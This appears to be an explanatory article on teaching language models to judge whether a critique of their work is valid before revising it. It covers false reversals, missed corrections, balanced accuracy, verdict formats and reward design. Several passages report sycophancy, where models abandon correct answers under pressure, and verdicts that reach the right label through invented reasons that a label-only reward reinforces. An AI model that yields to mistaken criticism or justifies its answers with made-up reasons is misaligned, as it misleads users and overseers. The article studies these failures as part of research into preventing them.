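# Training language models to judge a critique before revising

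## Authors, reviewers and the two ways of handling a critique badly

In many systems built on large language models, one model writes an answer, a proof or some code, something else points out faults in it, and the first model gets a chance to revise. The *author* is the model that wrote the work and decides whether to change it. The *reviewer* is whatever criticises the work, which can be a second model, the same model under a different instruction, a test suite or a person. This loop is now common practice. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists "generate, critique, revise" as a standard pattern and reports that working systems usually settle after one or two passes.

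This three-step scheme leaves out the author's decision, before revising, about whether the critique is right. An author can make that decision silently, by revising or not revising. It can also learn to write a *verdict* first, a judgment of whether the critique is valid and why, and then act on it.

The decision matters because reviewers are often wrong. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, a commercial tool that posts AI-written comments on proposed code changes. Of 31,073 comments that drew a reply from a developer, the developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. In 43.3% of the rejections, or about a quarter of the comments with replies, the tool had reported a defect that did not exist. Many of the other rejections concerned deliberate shortcuts or matters of taste. The real error rate could be lower, since fewer than one in ten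 of the tool's comments in these projects got a reply and people may answer mostly when they disagree. Still, an author that applied every comment would spend a lot of its time changing code to fix defects that did not exist.

### One bug report, three responses

In one of the rejected comments, CodeRabbit reviewed a developer's code for a web page that loads questions in batches. The code fetches the next batch when the user nears the end of the current one, provided that a flag called hasNext is true. CodeRabbit reported a critical fault, claiming that the code ignored the page number and so would go on loading pages forever. The developer correctly replied that the server sets hasNext to true only if another page exists, so the bug report was mistaken.

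A language model in the developer's place might revise without comment, adding a page counter and a loading flag as the reviewer asked. If the new code still works, the only loss is a pointless edit, but if the counter is off by one, the last page never loads and correct work has become wrong. Pointless edits, at least, are common. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026), coding agents without any special safeguard made them after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints.

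Or the model might leave the code alone, also without comment. That is the right outcome here, but nobody can tell whether the model traced the flag back to the server or never looked, because the file is unchanged either way. If the server had set the flag to true every time, the same bug report would have been a *valid critique*, one whose claimed fault exists in the work and matters to the task. Leaving the code alone would then have left an endless loop in the product.

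In the third case, the model first writes something like "Invalid. The server sets hasNext to false on the last page, so loading stops there." It then leaves the file unchanged again, but this time it has given a reason that anyone with access to the server's code can check. When the model makes no such statement, revising is *implicit acceptance* and not revising is *implicit refusal*.

### Two errors and a score that counts both

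An author can fail by giving up correct work or by holding on to wrong work. Bui defines the outcomes by whether the work meets the challenged requirement before and after the author's response:

| Before the response | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Work correct, critique mistaken | Correct work kept | **False reversal** |
| Work wrong, critique valid | **Successful correction** | **Missed correction** |

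Both errors are defined only by the result of the revision. An unnecessary edit is not a false reversal if the page loader still works. A hurried patch that leaves a real bug in place still counts as a missed correction.

Write p_FR for the share of correct work that the author breaks after mistaken criticism, and p_SC for the share of wrong work that it fixes after valid criticism. An author that ignores every critique has a p_FR of zero, a perfect result, because it never changes anything. Its p_SC is zero too, for the same reason. Anyone who reports only false reversals will therefore rank a deaf model first. Bui's remedy is to average the two shares that one would like to be high:

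balanced accuracy = ((1 − p_FR) + p_SC) / 2

An author that ignores every critique keeps all the correct work and fixes none of the wrong work, so it scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. An author that obeys every critique, breaking all the correct work and fixing all the wrong work, also scores 0.5. One that breaks a tenth of the correct work and fixes six tenths of the wrong work scores 0.75. Bui also gives a version that weights each error by how serious it is, for cases where one is worse than the other, such as when a needless change could bring down a payment system.

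One experiment made a real model behave much like the deaf model. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and answered every reply, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee then tried *steering* on one of them, Qwen3-4B, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations that was meant to make it keep its answers. False reversals fell from 6.1% to zero, but successful corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy did not change. Balanced accuracy fell from about 0.54 to 0.51, nearly the score of a model that never changes its answer, so the drop in false reversals alone would give a misleading picture of the result.

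Lee ran that test without letting the model reason before its final answer, which greatly affected the results. When allowed up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for its reply, the unsteered model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a balanced accuracy of about 0.65. So the two errors don't have to change together, although they did when the model couldn't reason first.

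A model can also do worse than ignoring every critique. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Averaging the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected gives a score of roughly 0.37 to 0.42, compared with 0.5 for a model that ignores every critique. This is probably because a chemistry question has many wrong answers, so a model that changes a wrong answer without finding the mistake will usually produce another wrong one.

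Balanced accuracy has a blind spot of its own, because it takes no account of how good the author was to begin with. Let *a* be the author's accuracy before the criticism, *k* its false reversal rate and *c* its correction rate. Lee writes the change in accuracy when every answer meets the same challenge as

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only if *a* is below c / (c + k). On one set of science questions the model OLMo-2 7B had a *k* of 12.8% and a *c* of 36.8%. That is a respectable balanced accuracy of 0.62, with a break-even point of 74.2%. But the model had already answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, and the challenge cost it an estimated 1.2 points (the margin of error is wide enough to include a small gain). The better the author, the more correct work it has to lose, and the fewer false reversals it can afford.

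Researchers mostly study the first error under the name of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a person or agent at the expense of accuracy. In the standard case, a model drops a correct answer because the user seems unhappy with it. Remedies that target only sycophancy tend to be blunt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Across open-weight models and several remedies for sycophancy, the two rates had a correlation of 0.90, so whatever made a model yield less to users also tended to make it learn less from good sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures two kinds of change separately. In "unsupported yielding" a model leaves a right answer after pushback that contains no new information, and in "rational updating"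 it fixes a wrong answer after someone supplies relevant evidence. These are close to false reversal and successful correction, except that here the correct feedback comes with evidence and the incorrect feedback doesn't. A model could therefore do well by telling evidence from bare insistence, without ever catching a critique that is detailed and wrong, such as the bug report about the page loader.

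### What training can teach an author

Most training in this field uses two methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* takes examples, each a prompt paired with a good response, and adjusts the model's weights to make such responses more likely. Here, an example would contain a piece of work, a critique, a correct verdict on the critique and the right action. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, without needing examples of good responses.

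How the author learns to handle critiques then depends on what the reward counts. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), an author drafts a solution, a second model checks it and comments, and the author refines it. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so an author can do well without ever stating whether a comment was right. A reward could also treat each of the four cells in the table differently, but one that punished only false reversals would teach the author to ignore all comments.

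An early version of the loop skipped judging the critique. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted to make a model less harmful without human labels for harm. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then told it to criticise its own reply against a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times per prompt and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward from another model that had learned which of two replies is better, partly from AI-made comparisons.

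Bai and colleagues read samples from their largest model and found that some critiques were reasonable but many were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. The researchers also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Including the critique improved the harmlessness score for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. They kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to see.

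False critiques can do harm, even if the task in Constitutional AI made this less likely. The model was instructed to remove any harmful content when revising, so it knew what to do whether or not the critique had found the right fault. An overstated complaint about a harmful reply also still pushes the revision in roughly the right direction. In code, however, a needless edit may break a function that worked. Even in Constitutional AI, scores for pure helpfulness fell as the revisions went on.

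### When good feedback does not sink in

Missed corrections are harder to study, because a failed revision may be the reviewer's fault. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* by making the reviewer as good as they could. When an author model failed a problem, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a comment on what had gone wrong. This reviewer had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full worked solution, but the researchers masked the answer in its comments. The author model then tried again, with access to all its earlier attempts and the comments on them, for up to ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues ran this on nine tasks with three Llama models and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

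Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened out. For each task, the researchers had estimated a ceiling, the accuracy of an ideal author that made full use of the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the ceiling, a gap of about five to seven problems. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they ended 3% to 8% below it. An automated check, which agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample, classified why the two Claude versions never solved certain problems. In 62.8% to 100% of these cases, depending on the task and the version, the feedback was clear and accurate but the author failed to use it. Bad feedback accounted for most of the rest.

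The models acting as authors did make some use of critiques. With detailed comments, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Scores also rose when the researchers had the model generate 25 answers and discarded those it had already tried, but they remained below the ceiling.

Confidence explains part of the resistance. Jiang and colleagues sampled fifty answers to the same question and measured how much they agreed. Feedback made almost no difference when nearly all the answers matched, but when the answers varied widely, the models achieved 40% to 80% of the possible improvement. The researchers also asked the models whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view of the problem. The models said yes more than 95% of the time to the first question and more than 96% to the second, but their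 next attempts were still wrong. This is discouraging if a stated judgment is meant to govern the revision, though saying yes to a yes-or-no question is very different from giving a reasoned verdict on whether a particular fault exists.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. The models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are far stronger. The reviewer also received only wrong answers, so a false reversal could not occur, and an author that accepted every comment would have done best.

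Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both faults in the same models, again of an older generation. They asked the models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave them advice said to come from a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer less often when the prompt showed that answer (13.1% of cases) than when the prompt hid it (32.5%). But advice against its answer lowered its confidence more than the stated accuracy justified.

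Newer models still miss corrections. In *Seq@K* (2026), which tests models over successive rounds of feedback, GPT-5.2 failed one criterion on all five attempts because its revisions kept changing content that the feedback had never questioned. Revisions that addressed every point in the feedback often still failed overall because they broke a criterion that had passed before. Scoring only the criticised points would count those revisions as successful.

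Sometimes the failure has little to do with the content of the critique. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents whose reviewer was a software tool that returned an error message when a command failed. With the failed command and its error in the transcript, all six models became more likely to issue exactly the same command again. They repeated it token for token on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models copying the command from the transcript, and the wording of the error message made little difference.

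## What a verdict on a critique contains

A verdict written out in full has five parts, although the one on the page loader took only two sentences. The author identifies a *claim* in the critique (the code will load pages forever) and checks *evidence* (the server code that sets the flag). It then gives *reasons* that connect the two (once the flag is false, the page requests nothing more), a *label* (invalid) and the resulting *action* (leaving the file unchanged).

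Reviews often make several points at once, and each point needs its own verdict. Suppose an author model has written this function for a shop's sales page, which must show 0 on days without sales:

```python
def average_order(orders):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order.amount
    return total / len(orders)
```

The reviewer has three complaints. The function crashes when there are no orders, so it should catch the error and return None. It includes refunded orders, which distorts the average. And it should use Python's built-in sum() instead of a loop. A complete verdict could look like this:

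| | Crash | Refunds | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An empty list crashes the function | The average includes refunded orders | sum() would be better than a loop |
| Evidence | Calling the function with an empty list raises a division error | The only code that calls the function removes refunded orders first | Both versions return the same results, and the project has no rule about loops |
| Reasons | The page must show 0 on days without sales, but it gets an error | Refunded orders never reach the function | Both versions are correct and easy to read |
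| Label | Valid | Invalid | Preference |
| Action | Return 0 for an empty list, not None, because the page rounds the result and cannot round None | No change | No change |

The complaint about the crash identifies a real fault but proposes a bad fix. An author that rejected the whole comment would leave the crash in place, and one that accepted it all would replace the crash with another.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

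When a model judges a critique of its work, it has to decide separately whether the work is wrong, whether the fault the critique describes exists, whether that fault matters to the task, and whether the proposed fix would work, because the answers can differ.

The labels in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separate some of these questions. Eight language models set each other mathematics problems and criticised each other's answers, with no trusted answer key. Other models judged the critiques, and human experts ruled whenever the judges disagreed. One label, "wrong_problem", is for an answer that contains errors, but not the ones the critic named. The paper's example is a proof that the critic calls circular when its real defect is a missing case.

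For example, suppose a model is asked to prove that n² + n is even for every integer n. It writes n = 2k and gets 4k² + 2k = 2(2k² + k), which is even. A reviewer objects that the proof is circular. The objection is invalid because the proof never assumes its conclusion, but the proof is still incomplete because it doesn't cover odd n. If the model rejects this critique, it has judged the critique correctly but its work is still wrong, so the label "invalid" shouldn't be read as "my answer is right". Balanced accuracy, as Bui defines it, omits this case because it covers only mistaken critiques of correct work and valid critiques of wrong work.

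Conversely, a critique's point can be true even though the answer stands. Marro and colleagues label this case too, and their example is inconsistent notation that affects nothing. Lin and colleagues report a real case in their study of CodeRabbit, where a comment correctly said that a new function did not handle errors. The developer replied that the project was still a prototype and that the omission was intentional. The comment was true but not valid, because a valid critique must name a fault that matters to the task.

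Users find correct but unnecessary comments about as annoying as incorrect ones. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 137 users of ByteDance's automated code reviewer, in which 12.4% complained about unnecessary comments and 10.9% about incorrect ones.

Testing a proposed fix can help show whether the fault is real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter for cases where a model judges that code fails its requirements and proposes a fix. The filter runs the original and fixed code on the existing tests and on extra generated ones. If both versions pass and produce the same outputs, the filter treats the fix as unnecessary and reverses the model's judgment. The result depends heavily on the tests, because if a real fault appears only on an untested input, both versions will pass and the filter will wrongly dismiss the complaint.

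### A claim with a witness

Marro and colleagues define a critique as a claim together with a *witness*, meaning something that certifies the error and that a checker can verify from a small part of the answer. A counterexample, a failing test or a wrong step in the algebra would do. For a question q, an answer a and a witness w, a checker V with a limited budget B returns one of three results:

Check_V(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

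The critique is valid if the result is "upheld". The checker must also be *sound*, meaning it never upholds a false witness. In the shop example, the witness for the crash is the empty list, which anyone can pass to the function.

An upheld witness establishes that the answer is wrong, but the lack of one means only that these critics did not produce an error that this checker could confirm. The definition also makes validity depend on what the checker can establish. A reviewer who writes "something is off with the totals" may be right about the code but has given the author nothing to check.

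Agreement between models cannot replace concrete evidence. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. A verdict's evidence row should therefore record something the author ran or read, such as the error from an empty list.

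Checking a specific claim may be much easier than solving the whole problem. Using GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, Marro and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far older model, answered only 15.7% of the problems correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 95.3% of critiques. This is encouraging for author models that must check a stronger reviewer, though less so than the 95.3% suggests. In the main experiment, the automated judges upheld 566 critiques, rejected 10 and sent 44 to humans, so there were few chances to show that a model can recognise an invalid critique.

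### What invalid comments look like in practice

Developers' replies to automated reviewers show which faults in a critique an author would have to catch. In Lin and colleagues' data, developers most often rejected a comment because the defect it reported did not exist. Another 10.0% of rejections were of comments outside the scope of the change. In one, CodeRabbit warned about styling syntax when the developer was only reworking one component of a sidebar. A further 4.7% were of redundant comments, such as advice to open a ticket about an outdated library when a ticket already existed.

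Most of the remaining rejected comments had some truth in them. Developers had deliberately chosen a weaker solution in 23.7% of cases, as with the prototype, and preferred their own style in 18.3%. All these shares are based on the developers' replies, most of which GPT-5.1 sorted into categories. Nobody independently checked whether each developer was right about the code.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions, none marked as resolved, of comments by the coding agents Copilot, Cursor and Codex. In 63 of them, the agent's comment was factually wrong. One agent reported a grammar mistake in a message that already used the singular correctly. In four more, the agent made something up, such as the removal of setup steps that had never existed. In another 12, it missed an existing fix, such as a check that one developer pointed out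 was four lines above.

A verdict needs to record the label and the action separately, as other discussions show. In 25 cases, the developers accepted the point but postponed the work, sometimes to a later change. In 114, they had accepted or addressed the suggestion but had not marked the comment as resolved. Inferring a verdict from the comment's status would give the wrong answer in all of these cases.

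Different kinds of comment also need different evidence. To refute a false bug report, the author model can trace the code or run a test. To show that a comment is redundant, it may have to search the ticket list. A deliberate trade-off is harder to prove, because the code alone doesn't reveal whether the author meant to leave something out. The model could excuse almost any fault by calling it deliberate, so when it uses this label it should cite an instruction or design note written before the critique.

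A comment can call for a revision without naming a fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe met the original request, but the user has since added a requirement. When the researchers had a model sort real feedback, it judged that only 47.9% of the cases contained something that should apply to every user with the same question. An author without a label for new requirements would have to wrongly call the first recipe faulty or refuse a reasonable request.

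### Yes, no and "cannot tell"

A yes/no label is enough when the only decision is whether to keep one comment. In ByteDance's system, for example, one model finds possible faults and a second keeps or discards each comment. For a review with several points, a single label loses information. Marro and colleagues label a critique "mixed" if it makes both correct and incorrect claims, and count it as upheld. That suits a benchmark, where one real error is enough to make an answer wrong. But an author that received only "upheld" for the shop review would not know whether to fix the crash, the refunds or the loop.

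Even with one label per point, it matters whether the model judges the points together or separately. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for models that judged answers against a list of criteria. Judging all the criteria at once reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller of two judges more likely to decide that a criterion was met, especially for criteria early or in the middle of the list. The study tested criteria rather than critiques, but a model that judges a long review in one pass could well make the same kind of mistake. Separate judgments take more compute, since the model has to run once for each point.

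People reviewing code sometimes need a third option. In Lin and colleagues' data, 7.3% of CodeRabbit's comments led developers to consult colleagues, for example because only the team running the server could say whether a fault was real. Models also need a third option because they tend to judge worse where they most need help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had the small model Qwen3-8B try to repair each one with and without feedback. They then had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the two repairs in cases where only the one made with feedback had worked. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time on those it needed feedback to fix.

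In that test, Gemini compared whole answers without seeing the feedback, so it might have done better if given a specific claim and a witness. Still, an author that must choose between "valid" and "invalid" will sometimes guess, and its label won't show when it has.

A model can also use the third option, "cannot tell", to avoid deciding. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes judges that marked every item "Unsure", or used only "Yes" and "Unsure", which made the final score either impossible to calculate or too high. "Cannot tell" is more useful when the author must also name what is missing and what should happen next. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a similar procedure for checking the code behind research papers. After the researchers reply to a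 complaint, one agent tests their explanation against the code and data. Another reviews the evidence, points out where it is insufficient, and recommends whether to close the issue, but humans make the final decision.

### Reasons first or label first

Most language models write from left to right, so each word can depend only on what came before. The reasons in a verdict can therefore influence the label only if they come first, and even then they may not be what produces it. Reasons written after the label can only explain or contradict a choice the model has already made. The evidence is mixed on whether putting the reasons first works better, though one would expect it to.

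Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria, in one of three formats: critique then verdict, verdict alone, or verdict then critique. The researchers used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models by reinforcement learning, and a stronger model graded the trained models on four test sets. Two judges, two trained models and four test sets made 16 settings. Verdict then critique came first or tied for first in 12 of them, and each of the other formats did so in three.

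The advantage of putting the verdict before the critique came mainly from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With that judge, verdict then critique was best or tied in all eight settings, and on one test set it scored 0.346, compared with 0.302 for critique then verdict. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, it was best or tied in only four of eight settings, and the scores for the two orders always differed by less than 0.02.

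Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then anchor its verdict on it. This is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. If bad critiques were the whole problem, giving only a verdict should also have beaten writing a critique first, since there would be no critique to anchor on. With the weaker judge, giving only a verdict did better in four settings, worse in three and the same in one. Verdicts matched their critiques more often when the verdict came first, but this would also happen if the model were justifying whatever it had just decided.

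These models were judges whose verdicts served as training rewards. None of them decided whether to revise its own work, and the experiment did not measure false reversals or missed corrections.

ByteDance's comment filter is a closer match, because it judges critiques. Sun and colleagues trained it in three formats and tested them on 400 further samples:

| Format | Kept comments that were correct | Correct comments kept | All comments discarded | Seconds per comment |
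|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.27% | 77.50% | 38.75% | 1.7 |
| Reasons, then label | 65.80% | 81.80% | 30.00% | 31.0 |
| Label, then reasons | 77.09% | 69.00% | 55.25% | 1.7 |

The system's designers put the label first because they cared most about not showing developers wrong comments and because the system could then stop after the first token. The choice is less obvious for an author, because this version would have discarded 31% of the correct comments, and each of those could become a missed correction.

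The comparison between the two fast formats is more revealing. Their figures imply that 200 of the 400 comments were correct. Of the 200 wrong ones, the label-only filter let 90 through, while the filter with reasons after the label let through 41. Both chose the label before writing any reasons, so the improvement must have come from *training* on examples that contained reasons. (The figures for reasons first don't fit the same count of 200 correct comments, so that row deserves more caution.)

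The order of justification and verdict made little difference in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), which had three models with about eight billion parameters check 500 factual claims against supplied evidence. Putting the justification first raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 86.2% to 89.0% for LLaDA, a model that doesn't have to write from left to right. It lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 88.0% for Qwen3, whose extended thinking mode was on, so it could reason before writing either part. These were single runs, and the largest gap amounts to 14 claims. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation before the verdict. Judges then generally did worse on easy items. On hard items, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the strongest did about the same or slightly better.

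A model that gives its label first may contradict it in the reasoning that follows. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that judges comparing two answers sometimes opened with one choice and then concluded that the other was better, in up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. Marro and colleagues' judges also gave the label first. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled a critique as incorrect, with a confidence of four out of five, and then explained that the critique was valid. A system that used only the label would have left a real error in the answer.

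## Rewarding correct verdicts and correct reasons

To learn to judge critiques, a model needs training cases that pair a task, a piece of work and a critique with the right label and reasons. For the complaint about refunded orders in the shop example, the label would be "invalid", because the calling code has already removed the refunds.

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on such cases and continues with reinforcement learning. A program can score the label by comparing it with the right answer, but scoring the reasons takes much more work.

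### Learning from labelled critiques

Scientific peer review is a large source of labels, because authors at some conferences reply to their reviewers in public. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) collected such exchanges from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and used them to fine-tune the small model Qwen3-8B. The model read a paper and a review comment, then predicted whether the paper's authors would agree and what they would do about it. On 1,000 held-out comments, 136 of which the authors had disputed, it correctly predicted whether they agreed 71.7% of the time. Always predicting "agree" would have scored 86.4% but caught none of the disputed comments. The paper's other figures imply that the model caught about half of the disputed comments and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the undisputed ones.

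These labels show whether the authors conceded a point, not whether the point was true. Authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to agree with a mistaken reviewer.

For *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had programmers check critiques directly. The programmers reviewed real comments from popular open-source projects, confirming 764 as technically correct and finding only 65 that were incorrect. To get more invalid examples, the researchers altered copies of correct comments by reversing a claim, naming the wrong function or attaching the comment to the wrong place in the code, which added 370 invalid comments.

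They then trained a judge called Sentinel. It receives a comment, the code change and the whole repository, runs commands to look for evidence, and decides whether the comment is correct. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a teacher. It had access to the correct label, which Sentinel did not, and proposed better next steps at key points in Sentinel's search. Sentinel was trained to imitate those steps. In one case, a reviewer had written "Unused import". Sentinel searched the version of the file from before the change, found no such import and was about to reject the comment. The teacher proposed opening the change itself, which added the import.

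Sentinel caught 49 of the 130 invalid comments in the test set, compared with 3 for the same model before training and 27 for GLM-5.3, the best of the general models. Sentinel and GLM-5.3 both accepted 98.7% of the valid comments. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on valid comments and its accuracy on invalid comments. Sentinel scored 0.68, GLM-5.3 0.60 and the untrained model 0.45. A judge that accepts every comment would score 0.5.

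Training helped a lot, but Sentinel still accepted 62% of the invalid comments. The scoring was lenient, since a model got credit for noticing and repairing an error in a comment even if it then labelled the comment correct. Because most of the invalid comments were altered copies, the results may not carry over to the mistakes that real reviewers make.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to re-examine a critique it has just written. For its training examples, *DeepCritic* (2025) uses a model to merge an initial critique of each step in a solution with a deeper critique that checks the first. But *RefCritic* (2025), which trains reviewers of mathematical solutions, reports that fine-tuning alone did not produce comprehensive critiques and that adding reinforcement learning helped.

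### A right label with an invented reason

The simplest reward for a verdict is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. To see what this teaches, take the mistaken bug report about the page loader, and suppose the model writes four verdicts on it. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, compares each verdict's reward with the average for the group. Verdicts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

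| Verdict | Reward for label | Relative to average | Reward for label and reason | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: the server sets hasNext to false on the last page | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Invalid: the code stops after ten batches (it has no such limit) | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Valid: the code has no page counter | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Valid: the flag never changes | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

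A reward for the label alone reinforces the verdict based on an invented ten-batch limit exactly as much as the one based on tracing the flag to the server. If all four verdicts had been "invalid", each would have received the average reward, and the model would have learned nothing about which reasons were good.

This problem, which *R-Align* (2026) calls "spurious correctness", is common. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that critique two answers and then choose the better one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was still flawed 26.1% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed 33.6% of the time. In one example, a judge comparing two answers about the French Revolution missed the historical errors in one of them and declared both factually correct. It chose the right answer because of its structure.

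The same mismatch was very rare when models solved mathematics problems, because a wrong method seldom leads to the right number. But a judge choosing between two answers, or an author choosing between "valid" and "invalid", can be right half the time by guessing. The percentages may be somewhat too high, since Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound only if it resembled one written by a person, who may have missed a good point.

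Newer models have the problem too. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians locate the errors in AI-written proofs and then asked eleven models to judge the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when the rejection also had to rest on sound reasons. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points.

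### How DeepSeekMath-V2 scores the reasons

Researchers graded critiques before anyone used such grades as a reward for proof checking. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split each critique into its smallest self-contained claims. *Precision* is the share of those claims that are true, and *recall* is the share of the claims in a good reference critique that the critique also makes. A critique with four claims, three of them true, has a precision of 0.75. If it covers two of the five claims in the reference, its recall is 0.4. GPT-4 judged individual claims correctly 85% to 89% of the time, about as well as a postgraduate student. The researchers used the method to evaluate critiques and did not train a model with it.

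In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built the grading of critiques into training. They started with a *verifier*, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives the proof a score. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, one with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

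R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by a format reward, R_format, which is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The earlier proof that n² + n is even covers only even n. Suppose the mathematicians score it 0. A verifier that wrongly calls the proof circular and scores it 0 earns the full reward, 1 − |0 − 0| = 1. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with *meta-verification*, which checks whether the faults named in an analysis exist and justify its score.

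Mathematicians first graded a set of the verifier's analyses. An analysis got 0 if all the faults it named were mistaken and 0.5 if only some were. If every named fault was real, it got 1, or 0.5 if the score didn't fit the faults or the wording was inaccurate. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. Its grade became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

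R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

For the incomplete proof, with the right layout, the rewards would be:

| Verifier's analysis | R_score | R_meta | R_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd n is missing; score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The proof is circular; score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd n is missing and the proof is circular; score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults; score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, an analysis that missed the fault gets a perfect R_meta because the grading instructions cover only the faults an analysis names. An analysis that names none therefore counts as reasonable even if the proof is plainly wrong, and the score reward has to penalize that mistake. No reward penalizes an analysis that names one real, fatal fault and overlooks two others. In the terms of *The Critique of Critique*, R_meta measures something like precision but not recall.

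With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. The earlier verifier had therefore been getting some scores right for bad reasons. The meta-verifier measured the improvement in quality, and the verifier had been trained to get higher ratings from that same model, so human graders might have found a smaller one.

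Meta-verification also let Shao and colleagues label new proofs without mathematicians. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs *m* meta-verifications and counts the analysis as confirmed if a majority agree with it. If at least *k* of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a score of 1. The system sends the remaining proofs to human experts or discards them.

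Suppose *n* is eight, *m* is five and *k* is two. Three analyses score the proof 0 for omitting the odd case, and the other five find no fault. For each of the three, at least four of the five meta-verifications confirm the omission. The proof gets 0, even though most analyses approved it. The majority vote is on whether a particular fault exists, so a minority of analyses can determine the score if the fault they found is real.

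This procedure relies on the observations that more attempts are more likely to find a real fault and that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. A proof would still get a perfect score if every analysis missed its faults.

### Rewarding a model for admitting a flaw

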